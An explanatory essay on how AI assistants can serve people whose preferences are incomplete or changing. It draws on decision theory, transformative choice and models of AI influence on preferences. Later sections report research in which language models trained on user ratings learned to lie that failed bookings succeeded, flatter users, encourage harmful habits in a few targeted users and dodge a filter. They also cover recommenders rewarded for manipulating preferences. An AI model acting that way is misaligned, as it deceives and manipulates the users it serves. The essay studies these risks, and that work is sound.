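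The reply is that Ana can remember what she has turned down. Elliott Thornley points out that people with gaps escape such traps if they never accept an option that is worse than one they gave up earlier. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops this reply into a formal rule for choosing over time, and shows that following it protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps. The rule would let Ana withdraw her acceptance and keep her present job, but not go back to the new job without the bonus.

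The rule makes Ana's choice depend on the past. A colleague with the same preferences and the same two offers, but who never had the bonus, could take the new job when Ana couldn't. Gustafsson's assumption that a rational person looks only at the options still ahead would rule this out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the rule's success counts against that assumption, and they cite many decision theorists who accept that rational people can have gaps in their preferences. Some researchers want to design such gaps into an AI's own preferences, so that it has no reason to resist being switched off.

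The reply seems sufficient for Ana, because she would ordinarily remember losing 500 pounds. An assistant that acts for her needs to remember it too. If it treated each offer as a fresh choice and tossed a coin, it could go through all three steps in an afternoon.

### What the assistant can do

Picking at random is quick and favours neither option. It suits choices with little at stake. If one flat has a balcony and the other a bath, and Ana has no preference, the assistant can toss a coin to decide which viewing to book, as long as it doesn't toss again when the next listing arrives. A coin is less suitable for her choice of job, because it would give her no reason to live with the result.

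A default is more predictable. Benavoli and colleagues assume one in their game with several utility functions, in which the person keeps the present arrangement unless the alternative is clearly better. This rule protects Ana from changes she hasn't chosen, but if the assistant applies it to every decision connected with the move, she will stay where she is without ever having preferred to. It is fairer to her if she picks the default, for example by telling the assistant to make no non-refundable payments until she has decided.

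Asking works well when the assistant doesn't know what she prefers, but a badly worded question can hide that she has no settled preference. "Which job do you prefer?" pushes her towards an answer that the assistant may then record as a lasting preference. The assistant would do better to ask whether she has decided, and to accept "no". It could also ask what she wants it to do in the meantime, which she may know even if she can't rank the jobs.

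Keeping both options open takes money or effort, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much Ana stands to lose. Suppose the new employer wants an answer by Friday but will wait another week, and a landlord will hold a flat for that week for 60 pounds. If Ana comes to weigh her career and her home life as in u₁, the new job will be better for her by 0.8, which is worth 4,000 pounds to her. If she settles on u₂, her present job will be better by the same amount. Tossing a coin on Friday would have an even chance of giving her the wrong job, an expected loss of 2,000 pounds whichever way she settles. The extra week is therefore worth 60 pounds if it gives her a fair chance of making up her mind. If she is just as undecided a week later, she has lost the 60 pounds, and if she kept delaying, the employer would give the job to someone else.

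The assistant can use the week to give Ana better information and then leave the decision to her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should do this with hard choices, helping the person make an informed decision while staying agnostic about which option is best, though Wang objects that standards for a good assistant can conflict. The assistant could find out about weekend work, arrange a call with a future colleague, and work out what Ana would have left each month after rent. If one of these facts settles the choice, she was missing information. If none does, she knows she isn't overlooking anything obvious and that more research is unlikely to settle it.

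This suggests that for important choices, the assistant should first look for missing facts, then ask Ana what she has decided, then keep both options open for as long as that is easy. It should use a default or flip a coin only when the stakes are low or there is no time to reach her.

An intention-aligned AI does much of this without a theory of how to handle gaps in her preferences. It looks for flats, avoids commitments that assume she is going, and leaves the choice of job to her. But if it can't reach her about an urgent deposit and doesn't pay it because she hasn't authorised it, it is following a default that favours staying.

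What a preference-aligned AI does depends on how it represents her preferences. If it uses a single utility function, it has already ranked the jobs, so it treats the 60 pounds for an extra week as a waste and starts arranging the move. If it uses a set of functions, it can recognise that she has no settled preference and that waiting is worth the money. But if she never comes to prefer either job, her preferences don't determine which one it should help her take, so it needs a further rule.

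Ana can supply that rule by deciding. Suppose she accepts the new job on Thursday without coming to prefer it, and on Friday her present employer offers her 500 pounds to stay. An AI that averages her two functions now scores staying at 5.6 and going at 5.5, so it tries to reverse her decision. An AI that keeps both functions still finds a gap in her preferences, and it can't tell from them that she has already decided. An intention-aligned AI tells her about the offer and keeps looking for a flat.

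## Which preferences count when a person changes?

Ana's tastes may change after a year in the new city, even if her assistant does nothing to change them. People's wants shift as they grow older, take new jobs or get tired of things, so an AI that serves someone for years has to choose which of that person's preferences to serve.

### How much preferences move

Some preferences change within days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 such pairs. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including how long they had waited, how many children depended on them and how much they drank before their diagnosis. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the layout each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results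 cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions over a period of up to two weeks.

On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

Lapses of attention probably explain some of these changes but not all. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's answers from each session, and found that models from sessions further apart matched less closely. This suggests that the way people decided was changing, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Nearly half the participants belonged to groups that tended to rely increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. Their choices alone don't show whether they were getting tired or had worked out what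 they thought.

The instability also made people harder to predict. A small neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. With a language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. Some of this error is unavoidable. If someone picks one patient 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, with no pattern, even the best possible prediction will be wrong one time in five. But in the least stable group, errors also rose with the number of questions since training, clearly in three of four tests, as you would expect if those people's preferences were moving away from what the model had learned. The study lasted only days and asked which strangers should get a kidney, so it doesn't show how stable Ana's taste in flats is.

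People also seem bad at predicting how they will change. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described an "end of history illusion", based on studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, people believed they had changed a lot in the past ten years and would change little in the next ten. In one study, people would pay an average of 129 dollars to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only 80 dollars to see their favourite band from ten years earlier. Much of this evidence compares predictions with memories, so part of the gap may come from people exaggerating how much they have already changed. Even so, Ana's certainty that she will always want a garden is weak evidence that she will.

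### Learning, temptation and lasting change

When Ana's choices change, she may simply have learned something. If she drops her favourite street after hearing about the freight trains, she wanted quiet both before and after, so the assistant doesn't have to choose between her earlier and later preferences.

Some economists and philosophers have tried to explain all changes of preference in a similar way, by finding something the person wanted throughout. Richard Pettigrew, in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), gives the example of someone who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and vintage steam trains at ninety. This person may have wanted physical pleasure all along, and only their body has changed. Pettigrew doubts that this works for someone who starts to value family over friends after becoming a parent, because it is hard to name anything they wanted throughout that would explain the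 switch.

Other changes are brief. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) observes that someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another one, and that it would be strange to call this a change of values. Yet the usual methods of learning a reward function don't separate hunger, mistaken beliefs and values. They record only that the person now rates the same thing differently.

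Temptation is a brief change in preferences that the person rejects both beforehand and afterwards. A lasting change doesn't reverse like this. Pettigrew's examples include people who drift from the political left to the right as they age, people whose values shift after they are diagnosed with a serious illness, and recruits who become more conformist after joining the police. Moving to another country can also cause a lasting change.

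These kinds can be hard to tell apart at the time. If Ana suddenly asked for flats at 1,400 pounds, the assistant would see the same request whether she had received a pay rise, been tempted by a photograph or stopped caring about saving.

### Temptation: five minutes online

Pettigrew illustrates the problem of temptation with an example from his own working day. At 1.00 he would like to spend five minutes on social media. He knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty, and that by 1.31 he will wish he hadn't.

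| Time | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Five minutes | None | Thirty minutes |
| 1.05, if he has logged on | Thirty minutes | Five minutes | None |
| 1.31 | Five minutes | None | Thirty minutes |

If he does what he most prefers at each moment, he logs on at 1.00 and stays on at 1.05. He ends up with the outcome he ranked last at the start and ranks last again at the end.

One solution is sophisticated choice, which means predicting what he will do at 1.05 and deciding accordingly. Logging on will lead to thirty minutes, so his real options at 1.00 are thirty minutes and none, and he stays offline. He avoids the worst outcome but gives up the one he wanted most.

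He does better if he can bind himself. At 12.59 he could install an app that logs him off after five minutes. Suppose that five minutes online is worth 5 to him, staying offline 0 and thirty minutes online −5, and that installing the app subtracts 1. With the app he gets 5 − 1 = 4. Without it, sophisticated choice gives him 0, so the app is worth installing as long as installing it subtracts less than 5.

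Resolute choice would spare him even that. He decides at 1.00 to log off after five minutes, and does so. But at 1.05 he would rather stay, so he needs a reason to keep to the plan. If the reason is that people must always follow the plan they once thought best, anyone who planned their whole life at twenty could never act on a new preference. Bratman's account of intention is less strict, but the craving at 1.05 is still a poor reason to reconsider on that view, because he expected it when he made the plan.

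Some theorists instead treat the man at 1.00 and the man at 1.05 as separate selves who belong to one team and can compromise or vote. At two of the three times in the table, he prefers five minutes to thirty, so five minutes would win a vote. But if every minute from 1.00 to 1.31 counts as a self, most of the selves want to stay online. The self at 1.05 also acts last, so he doesn't need to bargain unless he already cares about the team.

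The last solution is to say that the wish for thirty minutes is a base urge and that his true self wanted five minutes throughout. This is plausible for social media, since he disowns the urge before and after he feels it. In other cases someone has to decide which preferences belong to the true self, and leaving that to an AI would be risky.

Ana can use several of these methods. If she knows that photographs of expensive flats will tempt her, she can avoid browsing, or look and resolve not to spend more than 1,200 pounds. She can also tell the assistant to hide every flat above that price. With an assistant, she can set up this kind of binding in one sentence, but if she can cancel it just as easily, it may not hold when she needs it.

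On some views, there is also a moral reason not to bind someone. Many philosophers think that removing a person's options reduces their autonomy, meaning their control over their own life. Pettigrew asks whether an app that limits the man at 1.05 takes autonomy from him or helps the whole person run his life. The answer depends on whether autonomy belongs to a person at a moment or over a lifetime.

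### Transformative choices

Siding with the earlier preference is easy when the later one lasts half an hour and the person regrets it, but lasting changes are harder to judge. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by having that experience and also changes what they care about most. Her best-known example is becoming a parent.

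Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes struggling for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He values time with his friends and would have less of it as a parent. But he has watched friends become parents and come to value time with their child more than time with anyone else. He shouldn't adopt if he goes by his present preferences, but he should if he goes by those he would probably have afterwards. The usual advice to choose what one most prefers doesn't help, because it doesn't specify which preferences to use.

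Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested asking which preferences one would prefer to have. One of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time, but wishes he cared about seriousness slightly less. That wish gives him a reason to spend more time with a light-hearted friend. But wishes about one's own preferences can change too. A person who is glad to be child-free may adopt a child and then be equally glad to be someone who puts their child first.

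### Weighing Ana's selves

Pettigrew's own proposal is to treat a person as a series of selves and to choose by a weighted average of their utility functions. Suppose that Ana, instead of being torn, now has a clear preference for staying. Staying is worth 10 to every self of hers. Moving is worth 4 to her now, but it would be worth 12 to her afterwards, because she would come to love the city. If her present self has weight w and her later self has the rest, then

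value of moving = 4w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 8w.

This is greater than 10 only if w is less than one quarter. With equal weights, moving scores 8, so she stays. Moving wins only if her later self counts more than three times as much as her present self, because her present self would lose 6 points and her later self would gain only 2.

The result depends on the weights, and it isn't clear how to set them. Pettigrew asks whether the self who makes the decision should count for more, and whether past selves should count at all. One could weight each self by how long it lasts. If Ana has had her present outlook for one year and would keep the new one for nineteen, her present self gets a weight of 0.05 and moving scores 11.6. But this rule would favour almost any change that lasted long enough and left her pleased with it.

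An alternative, which draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, gives a future self less weight the weaker its connections to the present one, such as shared memories and beliefs. This protects Ana from having to live for a near-stranger, but it gives the least weight to the selves who have changed most, whose interests are the ones in dispute.

Past preferences raise a similar question. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to be a musician, then lost all interest and turned to physics. If she is invited to join a band and offered a place to study physics on the same day, it would be odd for her to choose the band because she used to want it. Ana's past preferences seem to matter more if she spent her twenties working extra shifts to pay for a life in the city, since giving up that life would defeat the purpose of that work.

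The calculation also assumes that the selves' numbers are on the same scale. Suppose that one point on the later self's scale really stands for twice as much as one point on the present self's. The later self's gain then counts as 4 points instead of 2, and moving wins whenever

4(1 − w) > 6w,

or when w is below 0.4. No choice that Ana makes today would reveal which scale is right.

Then there is the question of how she could know that moving will be worth 12. Paul argues that people can't imagine a transformative experience well enough to put a value on it. Pettigrew's answer is to treat the value as uncertain and estimate it from the experience of people who have already made the change. Suppose that 70 per cent of people like Ana come to love the city, and value the move at 12, while the rest are miserable there and value it at 2. The expected value to her later self is

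0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 2 = 9.

That is less than 10, so Ana should now stay whatever the weights are. An assistant could help here because it may have better evidence than she does about how such moves turn out. Paul would object that Ana isn't choosing authentically if she relies on statistics about other people instead of imagining the life herself.

A deeper objection is that a person's present and later selves differ from the members of a committee, who exist whatever it decides and can argue with one another. The Ana who loves the city will exist only if Ana moves, and she can't speak up beforehand. Ana's present preferences may also already account for her future happiness. If she rates moving at 4 after allowing for how much she would come to enjoy it, averaging in her later self's 12 counts that enjoyment twice. If her selves are in fact separate, an assistant that serves only Ana has several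 principals and has to combine their wishes as it would for a group.

The idea of separate selves is still useful because it lets the assistant tell Ana that the case for moving depends on giving her later self more than three times the weight of her present one. She can then decide whether that seems right. An intention-aligned AI needs to do no more, because it acts on her decision. A preference-aligned AI that acts on its own estimate has to choose the weight, w, itself, and Ana's preferences can't settle that choice unless someone first decides which of them count.

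### Alice and the fast food

Self-binding is also difficult for an intention-aligned AI to handle. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that request and help her order fast food.

They analyse such cases by replacing the single reward function with a set of functions, one for each state of mind the person might be in. The designer must then choose which function to use to evaluate each action. Suppose Alice gave the first instruction on Monday and the second on Friday.

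| Preferences the AI goes by | If Friday's wish is a craving | If Alice has changed her mind for good |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's | Refuses | Refuses |
| Friday's | Orders | Orders |
| Those she ends up with | Refuses | Orders |

The bottom row looks best, but the AI has to act on Friday, before it knows which preferences she will end up with. A target that depends on those preferences also gives the AI a reason to influence them.

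If the AI always follows the latest instruction, it will order the food. But Alice gave Monday's instruction to stop it from doing that, and under this rule she could never use the AI to bind herself. If it always follows the earlier instruction, she can't change her mind. Alice gave both instructions and meant what she said each time.

It helps to ask what plan would make sense of Monday's instruction. Alice said "any" request, but she was presumably trying to protect herself from cravings. If her doctor has since told her that the diagnosis was wrong, the reason for the rule is gone and the AI can order the food. If she is just hungry and it's late, she is in the situation the rule was meant for.

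When the AI can't tell a craving from a considered change of mind, it could delay. For example, Alice could agree on Monday that any cancellation takes effect after 24 hours. Most cravings would pass in that time, but a considered change of mind would last. If she has good reasons to cancel, she would have to wait a day, which matters little for fast food but would matter a great deal for medicine. The effect of a refusal also depends on how much the AI controls. If Alice can ring the restaurant herself, a refusal only reminds her of what she decided. If the AI handles all her payments, the same refusal could prevent her from eating what she likes.

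### Dropping anchor or chasing the horizon

*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) discusses the same problem for AI advisers that help people live by their own values. Such an adviser keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to be, and gives advice that should bring the two closer. It "drops anchor" if it keeps the values the user started with, and "chases the horizon" if it adopts whatever values they have now.

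In Lang's example, a user asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The adviser brings up the user's wish to be a vegetarian, and the user replies that this isn't who they are. The adviser may have misunderstood the user from the start, the user's values may have changed, or the user may still hold the old values and be denying it because living up to them is hard. A user who says they "never" cared about avoiding meat is reporting a misunderstanding, and one who says they "no longer" care is reporting a change, but either could be deceiving themselves.

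Lang rejects both always holding a user to earlier preferences and always following the latest ones. An adviser that did the first would miss real changes, and one that did the second would accept every excuse. By default, an adviser should support the values that the user endorses after deliberation, but these can be wrong. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing this is wrong. An adviser that treated his impulse to help as weakness would have urged him to turn Jim in.

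Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user examine the change together. The adviser might ask what the user was thinking and feeling, or whether their values had ever seemed too demanding before and what is different now. The more abrupt, important and poorly explained the change, the more explanation the adviser should require before revising its model. If the user feels they have betrayed themselves, that suggests weakness of will, while a sense of distance from the old value suggests that they have really changed. If the evidence remains unclear, the adviser should wait for more before revising its model.

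The kidney experiment supports the emphasis on asking for reasons, since people's choices alone didn't show why they had changed. But Lang doesn't test how well an AI could tell real changes from excuses. People who argue well would find it easier to get their changes accepted, and Lang concedes that people sometimes can't say why they feel differently. The burden of proof also falls on the new value, so an adviser that is often unsure will in practice stay with the old one.

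Lang's adviser can withhold judgement while the user decides what to eat, but Alice's assistant must either order the food or not. Unless she has bound herself in advance, the assistant can order the fast food on Friday without concluding that she has stopped caring about her health, and go back to suggesting healthy meals on Saturday.

### Static and dynamic alignment

Developers face a similar choice when they decide whether an AI should keep learning about its principal after training. A statically aligned AI keeps the aims its principal had during training, while a dynamically aligned AI updates its aims as the principal's wants change. To adapt Christiano's example, if the principal liked apples in spring but prefers oranges by autumn, the static AI keeps buying apples and the dynamic one switches to oranges.

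A static AI can hold people back. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the initial preferences of its user, Charlie, and then works to satisfy them. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even though he would otherwise have come to question them. But a static AI doesn't have to keep watching its user, and an outsider can't redirect it by faking a change in what the user wants. To keep up with Ana, a dynamic assistant would need continuing access to data such as her messages and purchases.

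Dynamic alignment also doesn't specify which of Ana's present wants the AI should serve when they conflict. For example, she may want to exercise every day, as she resolved at New Year, but also want to go to bed tonight without exercising.

Part of the answer lies in how fast the AI updates. A simple rule is

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × latest evidence,

where a is between 0 and 1. At a = 0 the AI drops anchor, and at a = 1 it chases the horizon. Suppose Ana has long valued a garden at 10, and one evening she chooses as if it were worth only 2. With a = 0.1, the estimate falls to 9.2, so one odd evening does little harm. If she really has changed and keeps choosing this way, the estimate is still about 4.8 after ten choices and 3 after twenty. Slow updating protects her from her whims but serves her badly for a while after a real change.

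An assistant can't update at one speed that suits every kind of change in preference. Keswani and colleagues note that methods which give recent choices more weight suit real changes of mind, while methods designed to resist noisy answers suit random changes, so a developer has to know which kind to expect. Ana could tell the assistant which preferences it should be slow to update. She might want it to follow her taste in neighbourhoods from week to week, but to accept a higher budget only after she has had a night to reconsider.

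## What if the AI changes the preferences it serves?

An assistant may cause changes in Ana's preferences even if it tracks them carefully. Suppose it keeps putting riverside flats at the top of her list, and after a month she wants to live by the river. It may have learned to show her those flats because they are plentiful, so anyone who wants one is easy to satisfy.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

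Carroll and colleagues, who gave the example of Alice and the fast food, modelled this problem mathematically. Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of an AI that acts step by step. In the standard version, each action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores each action. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total score. The extended model has a separate reward function for each of the person's "cognitive states", which include beliefs and moods as well as preferences, and the AI's actions can change which state the person is in.

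In the simplest example, Bob has two cognitive states. At each step, an AI can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob rates being shown the theories at −100 in his natural state and +100 as a conspiracy theorist. He rates doing nothing at 10 in his natural state and −100 as a conspiracy theorist. These last two figures come from a mathematically identical example in the paper's appendix.

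Suppose the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them.

| Steps | Total if the AI always shows the theories | Total if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The first exposure scores −100 because the natural Bob is still rating it. Each later exposure scores +100, so influence produces a net gain from the third step. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he would have told it not to.

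The natural Bob's rating may be too mild. If he rated the first exposure at −1,000, influencing him would be worthwhile only for an AI that planned at least 13 steps ahead. He could keep raising the penalty as the AI planned further ahead, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the conspiracy theorist could raise his own ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding the ratings also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which is as doubtful here as it was for Ana's present and later selves.

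### The reluctant poet

An AI that judged everything by Bob's original preferences would leave him alone. The same rule can make someone else miserable, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from Derek Parfit. In the example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He won't pursue this ambition unless his AI assistant motivates him, and an AI following the rule would do so.

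1. The assistant learns Derek's reward function while he still has the ambition.
2. By that function, the life of a poet is best, so the assistant encourages him to take it up.
3. Derek becomes a poet and finds that he dislikes it. His reward function has changed, and he now rates each step at −10.
4. The assistant still uses the original function, so it keeps encouraging him. After 50 steps as an unhappy poet, he has lost 500 points.

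An AI can change someone's preferences even when its objective ignores the change, and it can also stop them from changing. If an AI learned Bob's reward function when he was already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he drifted back to his natural state, it would draw him in again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Relearning his preferences later may not help, because by then he would ask for more of the same.

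An AI can change a person's preferences without talking to them. In a version of the computer game *Overcooked*, a person and a robot make soup together, and the person comes to enjoy whichever job they do. Each soup needs three onions and one delivery, so someone who likes handling onions has more to enjoy than someone who likes deliveries. A robot that tries to maximize enjoyment as it occurs has a reason to block the plates until a person who likes deliveries gives up and learns to like onions. A robot that serves the person's original preferences has a reason to keep them away from the onions, in case they start to enjoy them.

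### Influence compared with what?

Carroll and colleagues measure an AI's influence by comparing the AI with one that always does nothing. A policy influences a person if it changes how their preferences develop, or how likely those preferences are to develop in a particular way. Suppose 30 in every 100 people like Ana would come to want a riverside flat without the assistant, and 50 would after seeing its lists. If Ana comes to want one, nobody can tell whether she is among the extra 20, but the assistant's policy has influence either way.

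Carroll and colleagues say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that scores highest on it influences the person. The AI doesn't have to intend the influence. Even rewarding an AI only for acting at random would create such an incentive if random actions happened to change people's preferences. They chose this broad definition because they doubt that accidental influence is usually harmless.

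It is often unclear what would count as the AI doing nothing. In an example about a news recommender, showing ordinary news counts as inaction, though this choice is admittedly somewhat arbitrary. Ana's assistant has to put its list in some order. Sorting by price may make her think harder about rent than sorting by size would, and neither order is obviously what she would have seen without an assistant.

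### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences judge each step.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | Attraction | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum of each step's reward, judged by the person's preferences at that step | The person living through a moment judges it | Rewards the AI for creating preferences that are easy to satisfy, as with Bob |
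| Final reward | The sum for all steps, judged by the preferences the person ends up with | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection, so influencing Bob pays even in one step |
| Initial reward | The sum for all steps, judged by the starting preferences | Seems to remove any reason to change them | Locks preferences in, or makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The sum of each step's reward, judged by the preferences the person would probably have had by then if the AI had done nothing | Allows for ordinary growth | Gives up on helping people improve on that growth, and still makes Derek a poet |
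| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave preferences to develop as they would under inaction | Rules out influence | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The next step's reward, judged by present preferences | The AI doesn't plan to exploit future preferences | Can still influence people, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | The sum for all steps, judged by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Works well if the choice is right | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still move the person away from those preferences |
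| ParetoUD | No single sum: the policy must be no worse than inaction by any preferences the person could come to have, and impossible to improve by some without making it worse by others | Leaves no possible self worse off than inaction would | Often permits only inaction |

Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to final reward, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why such models flatter people or hide information from them.

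Final reward also gives an odd result for Derek, because the best policy is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop. When he stops, his old ambition returns, and judged by that ambition, the time he spent miserable was a success.

In the model, the AI knows all the person's possible reward functions and how its actions would change them, so collecting more data about Ana wouldn't remove these failures. A real assistant would have to estimate both the reward functions and its effects on them.

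### Planning far ahead and planning one step ahead

Bob would be safe from an AI that planned only one or two steps ahead. A short horizon rules out any influence that takes longer than that, and it leaves less time for later gains to make up for any reward lost at first. Carroll and colleagues analyse a simple class of cases in which the person has two possible reward functions and the AI can switch them permanently from the first to the second. They prove that if the average reward per step can be higher after the switch than without it, an AI that maximises real-time reward will have an incentive to make the switch once it plans far enough ahead. The initial loss of reward only determines how far ahead that is.

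But a short horizon can also create a reason to influence people. Misleading headlines get clicks now but make readers trust the recommender less later. An AI that considers only the next click will use them because it ignores this loss of trust, which an AI that plans further ahead will take into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon could also let a recommender discover how to make people addicted, which takes more than one step.

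Some influence scores more than doing nothing only at planning horizons that are neither very short nor very long. In one of the paper's examples, doing nothing gains 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step and eventually becoming negative.

| Steps planned | Influence | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
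| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

The AI influences the person if it plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead, and leaves them alone otherwise. A developer who found harmful influence at 10 steps could remove it by shortening the planning horizon to 5 or lengthening it to 16. A real assistant could influence people in many ways, each with its own range of horizons, so a horizon that removes one incentive to influence them may create another.

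### No worse than doing nothing

ParetoUD ("UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability") is the last objective in the table. It allows the AI to influence the person's preferences, but only if the AI's policy is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have.

In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction. Over three steps, the natural Bob rates doing nothing at 30. Showing him the theories even once would lower his rating to 10 + 10 − 100 = −80, so his natural preferences rule it out. The conspiracy theorist would prefer to see them every time, but the rule guarantees him only what he would get from inaction.

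Ana's assistant could still correct a wrong address in her calendar, provided no possible future Ana would want to miss the viewing. It could hardly recommend a neighbourhood, because some possible future Ana would dislike it. The possible preferences include any that the AI could produce by manipulation, even if it never does. A more persuasive AI can produce more preferences, any of which could rule out an action, so the rule gives it less freedom. That is somewhat reassuring, but it also means that an extreme preference Ana will never have could prevent the assistant from doing something useful.

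Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes the test, so the rule will probably recommend it in most real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious. They suggest that if no action is clearly better than inaction, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. This reply is reasonable for a feed of conspiracy theories but less convincing for a tutor or a therapist, whom people consult partly because they want to change.

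### Language models that learn to influence users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such incentives affect language models. The researchers started with a small model that its developer had trained to be safe. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave it good or bad feedback. They trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process. The conversations covered emotional support, ticket bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics.

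In the booking tests, the tool failed, but the users couldn't see this. They tended to react badly when the model reported an error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it questioned the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the political conversations, it learned to agree with users however extreme their views, and in the support conversations, it learned to encourage harmful habits when users wanted encouragement.

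In another version of the support test, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from information about their character and earlier conversations, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, didn't detect the difference.

Two remedies helped less than the researchers expected. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the problem, but in the booking tests the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, which was harder to detect.

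Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, and the researchers concede that their set-up for risky choices was unrealistic. The training also looked only one or two turns ahead, so these models resemble the clickbait recommender more than the AI that converts Bob. Much of what the models learned was how to mislead users or win a good rating. That differs from giving someone a lasting new preference, since a user who finds out that the booking failed will still want the ticket.

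Evidence from real conversations points the same way but is harder to interpret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might form false beliefs, hand over their value judgements or act against their own values. Severe risk of false beliefs, the most common of the severe problems, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these problems got a thumbs-up more often than average. On invented prompts, even a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. Sharma and colleagues mostly couldn't observe what users did next, and they note that people may simply like to defer.

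Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on people's ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that flaws in human feedback bias the reward towards agreeing with the user, and finds that this bias predicts which way a model's behaviour will drift. *Position* (2026) cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that made its models too flattering as a sign that the problem is not rare. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) objects that many papers attribute sycophancy to human feedback without testing the claim, and that this shifts the blame to users from developers, who tend to benefit when flattery keeps people using a product. The point about blame is fair, since users don't choose what a model is trained to maximise.

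In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of up to ten minutes with a language model moved people's reported values towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the rating scale, compared with AI material they couldn't interact with. The effect had faded by the next task, but even a brief shift could affect an important decision. If an assistant talks to Ana for ten minutes and then asks which job she prefers, it may record a preference she wouldn't have had before the conversation.

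In the other experiment, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) assigned people to talk to an AI every day about personal matters, about impersonal ones, or about anything they liked. After a month, the share of the personal group who named AI as a preferred partner for discussing personal issues had risen from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent, and the share who named other people had fallen from 82.6 to 72.3 per cent. The preference for AI hardly changed in the impersonal group. Some participants may have learned that an AI was more useful than they had expected, so the figures alone don't show that the change was bad for them.

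### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Bob's missing numbers come from an example about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates a nudge at −100 while she is tired, but at +100 once she has energy. The mathematics is the same as for Bob, yet many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the reward functions and the effects of the AI's actions may not be enough to identify the right behaviour, and that one may also need information the model leaves out.

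The researcher Nora Ammann, whose work they cite, thinks the missing information is how the change came about. She judges whether a change of values is legitimate by the process that produced it, whether or not the new values are good. Her examples all concern people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens attentively for weeks until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley had no opinion about jazz until a recommender system kept showing them videos about it.

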